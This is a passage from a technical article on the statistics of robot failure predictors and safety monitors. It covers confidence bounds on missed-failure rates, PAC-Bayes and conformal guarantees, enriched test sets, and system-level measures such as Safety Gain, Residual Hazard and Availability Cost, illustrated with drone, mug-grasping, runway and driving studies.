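For 15 flights, this gives p01 < 0.18. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. For the FNR, however, n is the number of failures, and the first drone test had only two. The bound on the FNR is therefore 0.78, so the data are compatible with a predictor that misses three crashes out of four. The second drone test has the same bound on p01 but a much lower one on the FNR, because nine flights would have crashed. Here are the exact upper bounds for all five tests:

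| Test | Missed / runs | Upper bound on p01 | Missed / failures | Upper bound on FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 0 / 15 | 0.18 | 0 / 2 | 0.78 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 0 / 15 | 0.18 | 0 / 9 | 0.28 |
| Mug, best network | 0 / 30 | 0.10 | 0 / 4 | 0.53 |
| Mug, middle network | 1 / 30 | 0.15 | 1 / 7 | 0.52 |
| Mug, worst network | 1 / 30 | 0.15 | 1 / 12 | 0.34 |

The bound on the FNR is lower for the worst mug network's predictor, which missed a failure, than for the best network's predictor, which missed none. A robot that fails often is a better test of a failure predictor because it provides more failures to detect.

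These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5 per cent risk of error on the upper side because the concern is that the predictor may be worse than claimed. Two-sided intervals put 2.5 per cent on each side, so they extend further. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2 per cent for 20 successes in 20 trials, while the one-sided limit would be 86.1 per cent. A paper should state which kind it uses.

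### All four cells together

If each of the four cells has its own 95 per cent interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value can be as high as 20 per cent. Covering the whole table with 95 per cent confidence requires wider intervals. *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Goodman, 1965) divides the permitted 5 per cent risk equally among the cells. With four cells, each interval may miss 1.25 per cent of the time, so about 2.50 replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula. Goodman's example was a table of ten failure modes among 870 broken machines.

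The approximation behind this method needs enough trials in each cell. The documentation for statsmodels' *multinomial_proportions_confint*, a Python function that calculates these intervals, gives the usual advice that every count should be at least 5. Each of the five robot tables has at least one count below 5. The function's other method, Sison–Glaz, is meant for tables with seven or more categories.

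A Bayesian method copes better with small counts. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one, and the simplest version treats all such sets as equally likely. After the test, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the four counts plus one. For the middle mug network, these are 7, 2, 4 and 21. The three approaches compare as follows:

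| Cell | Estimate | Wilson, one cell at a time | Goodman, all four jointly | Dirichlet posterior, each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | 0.200 | 0.095–0.373 | 0.078–0.425 | 0.090–0.355 |
| p01 | 0.033 | 0.006–0.167 | 0.004–0.223 | 0.007–0.158 |
| p10 | 0.100 | 0.035–0.256 | 0.027–0.311 | 0.034–0.243 |
| p00 | 0.667 | 0.488–0.808 | 0.440–0.836 | 0.451–0.771 |

The posterior's main advantage is that a computer can draw thousands of complete tables from it, each summing to one, and calculate any rate from every draw. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in that rate. For the middle mug network, the FNR is between 0.03 and 0.53. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies this method to a safety decision about welds. It derives a Dirichlet posterior for each true state of a weld from 246 labelled X-ray images, then uses the draws to calculate which action is best.

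The multinomial distribution also gives a quick approximate range for a weighted sum of cells, such as the residual failure rate. In the running example, this rate was 0.0159 with the fallback assumed earlier. If the fallback's own failure chances are known exactly, the range is about 0.010 to 0.022 with 1,000 flights. With 200 flights, it is about 0.002 to 0.030, so the engineer could not tell an excellent system from one that removes less than half of the crashes.

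The prior is a concern when a cell is nearly empty. In the first drone test, it lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on the FNR from 0.78 to 0.63, because it adds one imaginary caught failure and one imaginary missed failure to the two real failures. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) acknowledge in *Classifier uncertainty* that a flat prior on a rate is equivalent to two earlier observations and is usually questionable, but they still prefer it to the alternatives they considered.

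Their model uses separate flat priors for the base rate, the share of positives detected and the share of negatives recognised. It gives the same posterior for the false negative rate (FNR) as the four-cell prior. They also correct an earlier method that drew new tables of counts from the posterior and calculated rates from those. The extra draw roughly doubles the variance because the resulting rates predict what another laboratory would find if it repeated the test with the same number of cases, rather than estimating the underlying rates.

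When Tötsch and Hoffmann applied the model to 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, the 95 per cent intervals were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. Only one of the classifiers had been published with confidence intervals. One method for judging the purity of cocaine had recognised all 26 high-purity samples (interval 89 to 100 per cent) and 6 of 8 low-purity ones (43 to 95 per cent). This uncertainty would matter to a defendant whose sentence depended on purity.

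### Runs that resemble one another

All of these intervals assume independent runs. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. In the mug tests, for example, Farid and colleagues divided 18 mugs into six sets and made five attempts with each set. If one set includes a mug with an awkward handle, several of that set's attempts may fail for the same reason.

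Survey statisticians handle such clusters by reducing the sample size. With m runs per cluster and a correlation ρ between runs in the same cluster:

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With five attempts per set and a correlation of 0.25 (an invented figure), the 30 attempts give as much information as 15 independent ones. The upper bound on p01 for the best mug network then rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Attempts with new mugs would have added more information than further attempts with the same mugs.

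Changing the conditions between runs reduces the problem. For *Memory Without Curation* (2026), an operator reset and randomised the scene before every real run. The paper also pools results across tasks and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as interchangeable. Pooling the five tables above would give 2 missed failures out of 34 and an upper bound of about 0.17 on the FNR, far lower than the bound from any single test. But the pooled bound would apply to an average over two machines and five test settings, in proportions that would not occur in use.

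### How many runs are enough

Robot researchers have traditionally run few trials. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested robot-control models on real machines. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Some later papers do report them. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives the count and the Wilson interval for each task, and *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result of ten trials. For example, zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a success rate of up to 28 per cent.

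The recommended numbers of runs are much higher. *RoboLab* (2026) advises at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about a single task, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives about the same figure for reporting a single rate. Tötsch and Hoffmann derive that the full width of the 95 per cent interval is at most about 2/√n, so with 100 runs it extends at most about 10 percentage points either way. To estimate the FNR this precisely, all 100 runs must be failures, and the drone in the running example would have to make about 2,000 flights to produce that many.

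Comparing two predictors takes even more data. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 requires about 356 independent trials of each system, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the same calculation, telling an FNR of 0.4 from one of 0.3 would require about 356 failures for each predictor. Replaying both predictors on the same recorded runs could considerably reduce the number of failures needed.

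Sequential tests, which check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear, can also save trials. *Physical AI* describes one that needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which can save more trials because they carry more information than success or failure. That extra saving is hard to use for a joint table, whose entries are all yes-or-no outcomes. The stopping rule must be part of the test's design, because an engineer who checks an ordinary interval after every flight and stops when it looks good will overstate the result.

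Rare failures take many more runs to study. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that p01 is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. Showing that the FNR is below 10 per cent takes 29 caught failures in a row, since 0.9 to the power 29 is just under 0.05. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 runs. Showing that the FNR is below 1 per cent takes 299 caught failures in a row, and so about 299,000 runs.

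The 3,000 runs can also be falsely reassuring, because a low p01 may be due entirely to a reliable robot. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, p01 can't exceed 0.001 even for a predictor that never raises an alarm. The test would include about three failures, and even if the predictor caught all three, that would show only that its FNR is below 0.63.

Even good predictors will often fail these tests. A predictor whose true miss rate is 5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 failures in a row. The figures above are therefore minimums, and a sensible plan includes more runs and allows for a few misses. Farid and colleagues tested systems that succeeded at most 87.5 per cent of the time, and they write that their own approach may need a very large number of training samples to give meaningful guarantees for a system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of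 the time.

### Test sets enriched with failures

Because failures are rare, many researchers include a large share of them in their test sets. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 320 failed and 80 successful runs. Before using a joint table from such a set to estimate harm, an engineer has to reweight it to the real base failure rate, as in the example of the drone moving to easier rooms.

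Suppose an engineer tests the running example's predictor on 500 crashes and 500 safe flights. It catches 400 of the crashes and raises 50 false alarms. In use, 5 per cent of flights crash, so the failure cells are ten times too large and the success cells are too small:

| Cell | Share in the test set | Multiply by | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.04 |
| p01 | 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.01 |
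| p10 | 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.095 |
| p00 | 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.855 |

The result is the running example's table.

Because the engineer chose the number of crashes, the intervals should also treat the four counts as two binomial samples, one from the crashes and one from the safe flights, rather than as one multinomial sample. Tötsch and Hoffmann point out that the base rate in such a test set is known exactly, and their three-part model makes it easy to substitute a different one. Multiplying the interval for the FNR by the real base failure rate gives the interval for p01.

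For the 500 crashes, that interval runs from 0.0084 to 0.0119, while 1,000 ordinary flights with 10 missed crashes would give 0.0054 to 0.0183. The enriched set measures false alarms less well, because it contains only 500 safe flights instead of about 950. The gain is also smaller if the 5 per cent crash rate is itself an estimate. If it came from 1,000 separate flights with 50 crashes, the interval for p01 would widen to roughly 0.007 to 0.013.

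Enrichment still requires collecting failures, and 500 natural crashes at a rate of 5 per cent take 10,000 flights. Researchers therefore often choose or provoke failures in ways that change the mix of types. The surgical study's test set, for example, has the same number of runs for each type of failure within a task, 20 in simulation and 10 on the real robot. Suppose a predictor misses 10 per cent of a common type that makes up nine tenths of failures, and 60 per cent of a rare type that makes up the rest. Its FNR in use is 0.15, but a test with equal numbers of each type would give 0.35. Weighting each type by its real frequency corrects the estimate, provided those frequencies are known.

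Making the task harder produces more failures, but they may not be typical of normal operation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) obtains failures in simulation by disturbing the robot's surroundings and sensors. One control model succeeded on 79 per cent of undisturbed runs, but on 34 per cent when the camera changed and 64 per cent when the objects moved. A predictor might easily catch failures caused by the camera change because the images look strange, yet miss the ordinary failures that happen with a normal camera. Reweighting by the base failure rate corrects the proportion of failures but not the mix of failure types.

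One way to avoid this problem is to enrich only the training data. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict whether a simulated system, such as a quadcopter, would reach an unsafe state within a set time. Where unsafe starting states were rare, they added training examples around each one they found until the two classes were of similar size. For the test, they drew starting states evenly from the whole range. Their "false negative rate" is the share of all test cases that the network wrongly called safe, so it is p01, not the FNR. For the best network on each of three systems, it was between 0 and 0.0007, and they report Wilson intervals. These are valid joint probabilities for evenly drawn states, but a quadcopter in flight will visit some of those states far more often than others.

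## Error bounds proved before deployment

A confidence interval for an error rate requires test runs that were not used to train the predictor. If an engineer trains a neural network on 10,000 flights and then counts its errors on the same flights, the count will be too low, because the network has adapted to the quirks of those flights. A proved error bound corrects for this, so the engineer can calculate it from the training runs and still get an upper limit on the error rate for new runs from the same distribution.

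Farid and colleagues derived their bounds from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of machine learning theory. Many other robotics papers use conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from the ranking of past scores. The methods differ in which errors they limit and how often the limit can fail.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible predictors, and must fix it before looking at the N runs used for the bound. Farid and colleagues use a normal distribution over the weights of a neural network. Training on the N runs then produces a posterior, another normal distribution over the same weights. The predictor used on a new run is a random draw from the posterior.

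Each training run contributes one loss. The loss is 1 if the prediction for the whole run is wrong and 0 if it is right. The training error is the average loss over the N runs and over predictors drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training runs, every posterior satisfies:

misclassification rate ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. It is zero if the two are identical. Because the inequality holds for every posterior at once, it also holds for the one training produced, so the engineer can use the same runs for training and for the bound.

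Suppose N is 10,000, δ is 0.01 and KL is 10. The logarithm is then ln(20,000), or about 9.9, and the penalty added to the training error is √(19.9/20,000), or about 0.032. A predictor that is wrong on 7 per cent of training runs will be wrong on at most 10.2 per cent of new ones, unless the training runs were an unlucky sample of a kind that turns up at most 1 per cent of the time. Changing one quantity at a time gives:

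| N | δ | KL | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.097 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.003 |

The bound loosens only slightly when higher confidence is required, but a lot when the posterior is far from the prior. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, a poor prior can make such a bound useless even with abundant data. To avoid this problem, Farid and colleagues also trained the prior, using a separate set of runs.

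N counts runs, not time steps, because only the runs are independent. Time steps within a run can be correlated to any degree, since the whole run yields a single loss. Counting images instead would be a serious mistake. With 50 images per flight, it would inflate N to 500,000 and shrink the penalty to about 0.005, although the drone had still seen only 10,000 rooms.

The bound applies to the average over predictors drawn from the posterior. If a manufacturer drew one predictor and installed it in every drone, the bound might not hold for that predictor, which could be worse than average.

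### Bounds and measured errors in simulation

For the drone, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated rooms and used another 10,000 to train the posterior and calculate the bound. For the robot arm, they used 5,000 simulated environments for the prior and another 5,000 for the posterior and bound. They then measured the errors in new simulated environments, using 5,000 for the arm and 20,000 rooms for the drone's FNR and FPR.

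| Test in simulation | Base failure rate | Bound on misclassification | Measured misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 0.253 | 0.128 | 0.101 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.125 |
| Mug, best network | 0.124 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| Mug, middle network | 0.223 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Mug, worst network | 0.485 | 0.142 | 0.118 |

All five bounds held, by margins of 0.024 to 0.029. They are all lower than the base failure rate, so a predictor that never raises an alarm could not meet them. But if the robot failed on only 5 per cent of runs, as in the running example, such a predictor would meet even the tightest bound.

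When runs are easy to collect, an ordinary test can give a tighter limit on the error than the PAC-Bayes bound. With 20,000 test rooms, a measured error of 0.101 has a standard error of about 0.002, so the 99 per cent upper limit would be about 0.106, against the proved 0.128. The bound is more useful when runs are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

The proofs also cover only simulated rooms and mugs. To make the drone's simulated and real flights more alike, the researchers recorded the real drone's manoeuvres and replayed them in the simulator. On the real drone, they fed the networks artificial depth images generated from the measured positions of the obstacles. Strictly, the bounds still do not apply to the hardware tests. In one of those tests, the middle mug network's error rate (4 in 30) was slightly above the bound.

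### Separate bounds on the FNR and FPR

A bound on total error limits the FNR only loosely, because every error might be a missed failure. For the drone among random obstacles, the bound allows an FNR as high as 0.128 / 0.253, or about 0.51. Farid and colleagues therefore also bound the reweighted error, (1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR.

The FNR measured on the training runs can't be put directly into the PAC-Bayes formula, because the formula requires a loss for each run that depends on that run alone. The measured FNR is the number of missed failures divided by the total number of failures in the sample, so how much each miss adds depends on how the other runs turned out. A miss adds 0.010 if the sample contains 100 failures and 0.011 if it contains 90.

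The solution is to divide by a constant. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, gives a lower bound on the share of runs that fail (L1) and another on the share that succeed (L0). The new loss is (1 − λ) / (C × L1) for a missed failure, λ / (C × L0) for a false alarm and 0 for a correct prediction. The constant C, which is λ/L0 + (1 − λ)/L1, keeps the loss from exceeding 1. Dividing by shares that are probably too low overstates the error, and an upper limit on an overstated error is also an upper limit on the real one. The result is:

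reweighted error ≤ measured reweighted error + (5/3) × √[(1 − L) × ln(2/δ) / (N × L)] + C × PAC-Bayes penalty

L is the smaller of L0 and L1. The theorem as printed omits a factor of C from the left-hand side, but the proof includes it. Setting λ to 0 bounds the FNR, and setting it to 1 bounds the FPR. In the simulations, Farid and colleagues varied the weight on missed failures during training and found that the measured FNR and FPR stayed close to the bounds.

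Failures were common in those simulations. Suppose instead that an engineer trains the running example's predictor on 10,000 flights, 5 per cent of which crash, again with δ = 0.01 and KL = 10. Even if L1 were the full 0.05, the formula would add 0.17 and 0.63 to the measured FNR of 0.20, giving a bound of 1.00, which every predictor satisfies. With a million flights, the bound would be about 0.28.

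Farid and colleagues remark that a bound requires only a fixed number of examples of the rarer class. This is roughly true of the first added term, which depends mainly on the number of failures, N × L, but not of the last term in the FNR bound. There C is 1/L1, so the term depends on the failure share times √N. If failures become ten times rarer, keeping this term the same size takes about a hundred times as many runs, which would include about ten times as many failures.

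### Conformal warning systems

Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold for any existing score. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to warning systems for drivers and robots. Suppose a score measures how dangerous a situation looks, and an engineer has the scores of 29 past failures. The method assumes that a new failure is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the 30 is equally likely. The new failure's score is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 30 ranks. If the engineer sets the threshold to catch the 27 highest-scoring past failures, the alarm will miss a new failure only if it ranks among the bottom three of the 30. The chance of that is 3/30, or 10 per cent.

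This argument bounds the FNR without assuming anything about the quality of the score. Luo and colleagues illustrated this with a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With a target FNR of 0.05, the network had an FNR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.11. When they replaced its scores with random numbers, the FNR still met the target, but only because the system raised an alarm almost every time, which gave an FPR between 0.90 and 0.95.

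The method needs few past failures. For a target FNR of 5 per cent, it needs more than 19, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. They also prove that no method relying only on the order of the scores can do much better. Any such method with T past failures and a guaranteed FNR of ε has an FPR of at least 1 − (1 + T) × ε. With 9 failures and a 5 per cent target, at least half of safe situations would trigger an alarm. In a test on recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration, the FNR stayed within its bound and the FPR was well below 1 per cent.

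The calculation uses only failures, so the guarantee still holds if the base failure rate changes. An engineer can therefore calibrate on a dataset with a higher share of failures than occurs in deployment, as long as the mix of failure types is realistic.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) extended the FNR guarantee to whole quadcopter flights. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The predictor later raises an alarm if the quadcopter's state is too similar to the states in which the person stopped a flight. A missed unsafe flight has no alarm in any state, including its final, unsafe one, so the chance of missing the flight is no greater than the chance of missing that final state. The FNR is therefore at most ε, and the joint probability of a missed failure, p01,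 is at most ε × the base failure rate.

Under that bound, an alarm in the final state counts as a catch, though it may be too late to help. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping flights before they become dangerous or marking a state several steps before the failure. Either method builds the required lead time into the guarantee.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, bound the chance that the whole system becomes unsafe, which corresponds to the residual failure rate. Their monitor checks whether a camera-based perception system is still reliable. A guarantee for one check does not automatically cover a trajectory of correlated checks, so they adapt a conformal method to cover them all jointly. They also restrict the robot's movements so that a safe fallback is always within reach, because a drone that simply lands when its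 vision fails might come down on a road.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 10 per cent in the example with 29 failures is an average over calibration sets as well as over new failures. An engineer has only one calibration set. If it contains unusually obvious failures, the threshold will be too high and the predictor will miss more than 10 per cent of new failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that such a guarantee would hold on average over thousands of calibration sets but may not hold for a particular one.

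Schirmer and colleagues set out both kinds of guarantee for monitors of language models. Conformal risk control gives the average kind. For missed failures, it chooses the threshold with the fewest alarms that satisfies:

(number of failures missed in calibration + 1) / (number of failures in calibration + 1) ≤ ε

With 29 failures and ε = 0.1, the threshold may miss two. The high-probability method instead requires an upper confidence bound on the FNR to be at most ε. Schirmer and colleagues use a formula called the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. With the exact binomial bound and 95 per cent confidence, the threshold must catch all 29 failures, for the same reason that 29 catches in a row were needed to show an FNR below 10 per cent. If the scores have no ties, the two thresholds compare as follows:

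| Guarantee | Misses allowed in 29 | Average FNR | Chance that the FNR exceeds 0.10 | Chance that it exceeds 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 0.10 | 43% | 5% |
| High probability | 0 | 0.03 | 5% | 0.2% |

The stricter threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Both methods can bound the FPR instead, using successful runs for calibration.

Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Farid and colleagues tried conformal prediction on their uniform-noise example with a target of 0.05. The predictors met the target on average, but many of them individually did not. Luo and colleagues reply that the FNR varied little across 100 random splits of their driving data, with a variance of 0.0014 at a target of 0.06. But that is a standard deviation of about 0.037, more than half the target, although the small number of failures in each test set probably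 explains some of it. The variation was mild in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to damaged robots. Its worst calibration splits had loss rates of 5.7 and 5.8 per cent against a target of 5.

Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet, because the driver will probably face at most one collision. A company that sets one threshold for every car has another reason to want a high-probability guarantee, since an unlucky calibration set would affect the whole fleet.

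### Guarantees for recent robot predictors

Several recent predictors bound false alarms rather than missed failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a predictor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The predictor reads the model's internal features and produces a failure score at each step. The alarm threshold varies over time and is calculated from successful runs only, so that the score of a new successful run stays below it throughout with probability 1 − α. The FPR is therefore at most α, but the guarantee doesn't limit the FNR, since even a predictor that never raises an alarm would meet it.

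*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives two reasons for bounding only the FPR. A monitor that often raises false alarms is impractical, and without failure data or assumptions about what unfamiliar failures look like, nobody can guarantee that the monitor will detect them. Successful runs are also easier to collect from a good robot. Still, a bound on the FPR doesn't limit how many failures the predictor will miss, so it can't support a safety claim alone.

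*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. It limits both the FPR and the share of failed runs that have no alarm by the time of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes the procedure meets both limits. If no threshold passes, the method does not select one. A useless score would therefore probably produce no predictor, rather than one that never or always raises an alarm.

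In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the probability that a robot steering by camera will stay safe. They calibrate the predictions so that when the predicted probability is 0.9, the robot stays safe about 90 per cent of the time. This calibration concerns the true outcome given the prediction, so it bounds neither the FNR nor the FPR.

| Method | What it bounds | Type of guarantee | What it leaves free |
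|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues, total error | p10 + p01 | High probability | How the errors divide between p10 and p01 |
| Farid and colleagues, λ = 0 | FNR | High probability | FPR, unless λ = 1 is used too |
| Luo and colleagues | FNR | Average | FPR |
| Feldman and colleagues | FNR, and p01 if the base failure rate is known | Average | FPR |
| Schirmer and colleagues | FNR or FPR | Either | The other rate |
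| *SAFE* | FPR | Average | FNR |
| *Calibrated Latent Probing* | FNR and FPR | High probability | Base failure rate |

Bounds on both the FNR and the FPR give bounds on both error cells once the base failure rate is known.

### Distribution shift and rare failures

These guarantees depend on new runs resembling the ones used for training or calibration. *SAFE* sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and then tests the predictor on unfamiliar ones, where the proof no longer strictly applies. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors of this type on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. It averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over a range of alarm thresholds. With one control model, the original method scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered runs to the training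 and calibration data raised the method's score to 0.54. With a second control model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. The altered runs improved the predictors but did not restore the guarantee, because nobody can show that those runs match the conditions the robot will meet.

Even without any shift, a system can meet an overall guarantee and still miss many failures in one subgroup. Suppose a tenth of dangerous driving situations happen in rain. A warning system that misses 41 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest has an overall FNR of 5 per cent. Luo and colleagues name guarantees that hold regardless of the weather as a goal for future work. Such guarantees would require data on enough failures in each kind of weather.

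Every method needs many runs when failures are very rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a conformal guarantee of a 5 per cent FNR takes about 20,000 runs, and a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence takes at least about 59,000. A useful bound on total error is even harder to get, because it must be below 0.1 per cent, the error rate of a predictor that never warns of failure. With δ = 0.01 and KL = 10, the penalty in Farid and colleagues' formula falls below 0.001 only after about 12 million training runs. The penalty in other PAC-Bayes formulas shrinks faster when the training error is close to zero.

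## Tests of whole systems with and without a monitor

A joint table describes how well a monitor predicts failures, but passengers and bystanders care about what the whole system does. The most direct way to measure the monitor's effect on the system is to run it under the same conditions with and without the monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for this comparison.

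### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The measures use two scores for each test input. The safety score falls when the system does something dangerous, and the mission score falls when it stops doing its job. Averaging over all inputs gives:

Safety Gain = safety score with the monitor − safety score without it

Residual Hazard = safety score with a perfect component − safety score with the monitor

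Availability Cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

The "perfect component" is an imaginary version of the watched component that never makes a mistake. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the system with no monitor, so on a given test set their sum should be the same for every monitor.

In the simplest case, the component is either right or wrong. The safety score is 0 if the component is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 if the component is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The monitor changes the safety score only when it catches a failure, which raises the score from 0 to 1, so Safety Gain is p11. A missed failure scores 0 where a perfect component would have scored 1, so Residual Hazard is p01. A false alarm lowers the mission score from 1 to 0, so Availability Cost is p10.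 For the running example, the three measures are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.095.

These scores assume that all failures are equally bad, that every correct alarm prevents the harm and that false alarms are never dangerous. That means setting both a and b to zero in the formula for the residual failure rate.

### Runway detection with three monitors

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the simple scores to test monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there.

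One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the designers had specified. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The last looked for unusual values inside the network. An alarm from any of them rejected the image. The last two columns of this table follow from the others:

| Monitor | Safety Gain (p11) | Residual Hazard (p01) | Availability Cost (p10) | Correct silence (p00) | Misclassification rate |
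|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.202 |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.639 | 0.315 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.648 | 0.311 |
| Network values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.732 | 0.228 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.487 | 0.416 |

With all three monitors, the hazard roughly halves while the misclassification rate doubles, because that rate counts false alarms as heavily as missed failures.

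Most of the halving comes from using the network less often. The combined monitors reject 40.8 per cent of images, and rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the hazard to about 0.120. The network is wrong on only 24 per cent of the rejected images, compared with 20 per cent of all images, and it is still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that the monitors accept. The monitor of network values does better, since 38 per cent of its alarms are correct.

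Dario and colleagues also added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The image-properties monitor rejected every image, which gave a Residual Hazard of zero and an Availability Cost of 0.184, the same as a permanent alarm would give. The monitor of network values, which did best on clean images, had a Residual Hazard of 0.769. Dario and colleagues consider mass rejection acceptable for rare corruptions but conclude that monitors like these still reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems.

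### Scoring the same monitor by errors and by outcomes

The runway study scores single images, so it can't show how many landings would have gone wrong. Guerin and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the same monitor both on how well it classified errors and on what happened to the system.

In one case, the researchers simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The car brakes when its object detector finds a pedestrian in its path, and the monitor also stops it if the image loses contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly suddenly. The researchers ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the images. They counted any frame with a missed or imaginary object as an error for the classifier score, and used collisions and driving time for the outcome score.

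*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes the other case, a drone that has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A neural network labels the ground in a camera image, and the software ranks possible landing sites away from roads and buildings. The monitor examines each site at higher resolution, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The classifier score rates the monitor's decisions on the proposed sites, while the outcome score rates the site where the drone lands.

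| Test | Scored by | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.757 |
| Pedestrian | Outcomes | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Landing | Errors | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 0.805 |
| Landing | Outcomes | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 0.338 |

Landing has no Availability Cost because an emergency landing has no mission beyond safety. The fall in its Safety Gain from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The first pair of landing figures are probably shares of the unsafe sites only, since they add up to one even though some of the proposed sites were safe. The last column, which divides Safety Gain by the total hazard, is a fairer comparison. Both monitors still look much worse there when scored by outcomes.

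In the pedestrian test, a monitor can catch many errors without preventing many collisions, partly because many of the frames the detector gets wrong are harmless, for instance when it overlooks someone on the pavement. Without the monitor, about 15 per cent of the simulations (8 of 53) ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented half of those. Even that figure of 50 per cent may be too high, because the simulated car stops instantly.

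The Availability Cost rises from 0.065 to 0.800 because a stop ends the drive. False alarms on 6.5 per cent of frames amount to about 14 per simulation, and the first one prevents all the driving that would have followed.

In the landing test, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. If the monitor rejects a safe field, the next site may be worse, or the drone may drop by parachute onto a road. The classifier score does not count false alarms, so it leaves out this harm. On some images, the monitor's Safety Gain was negative.

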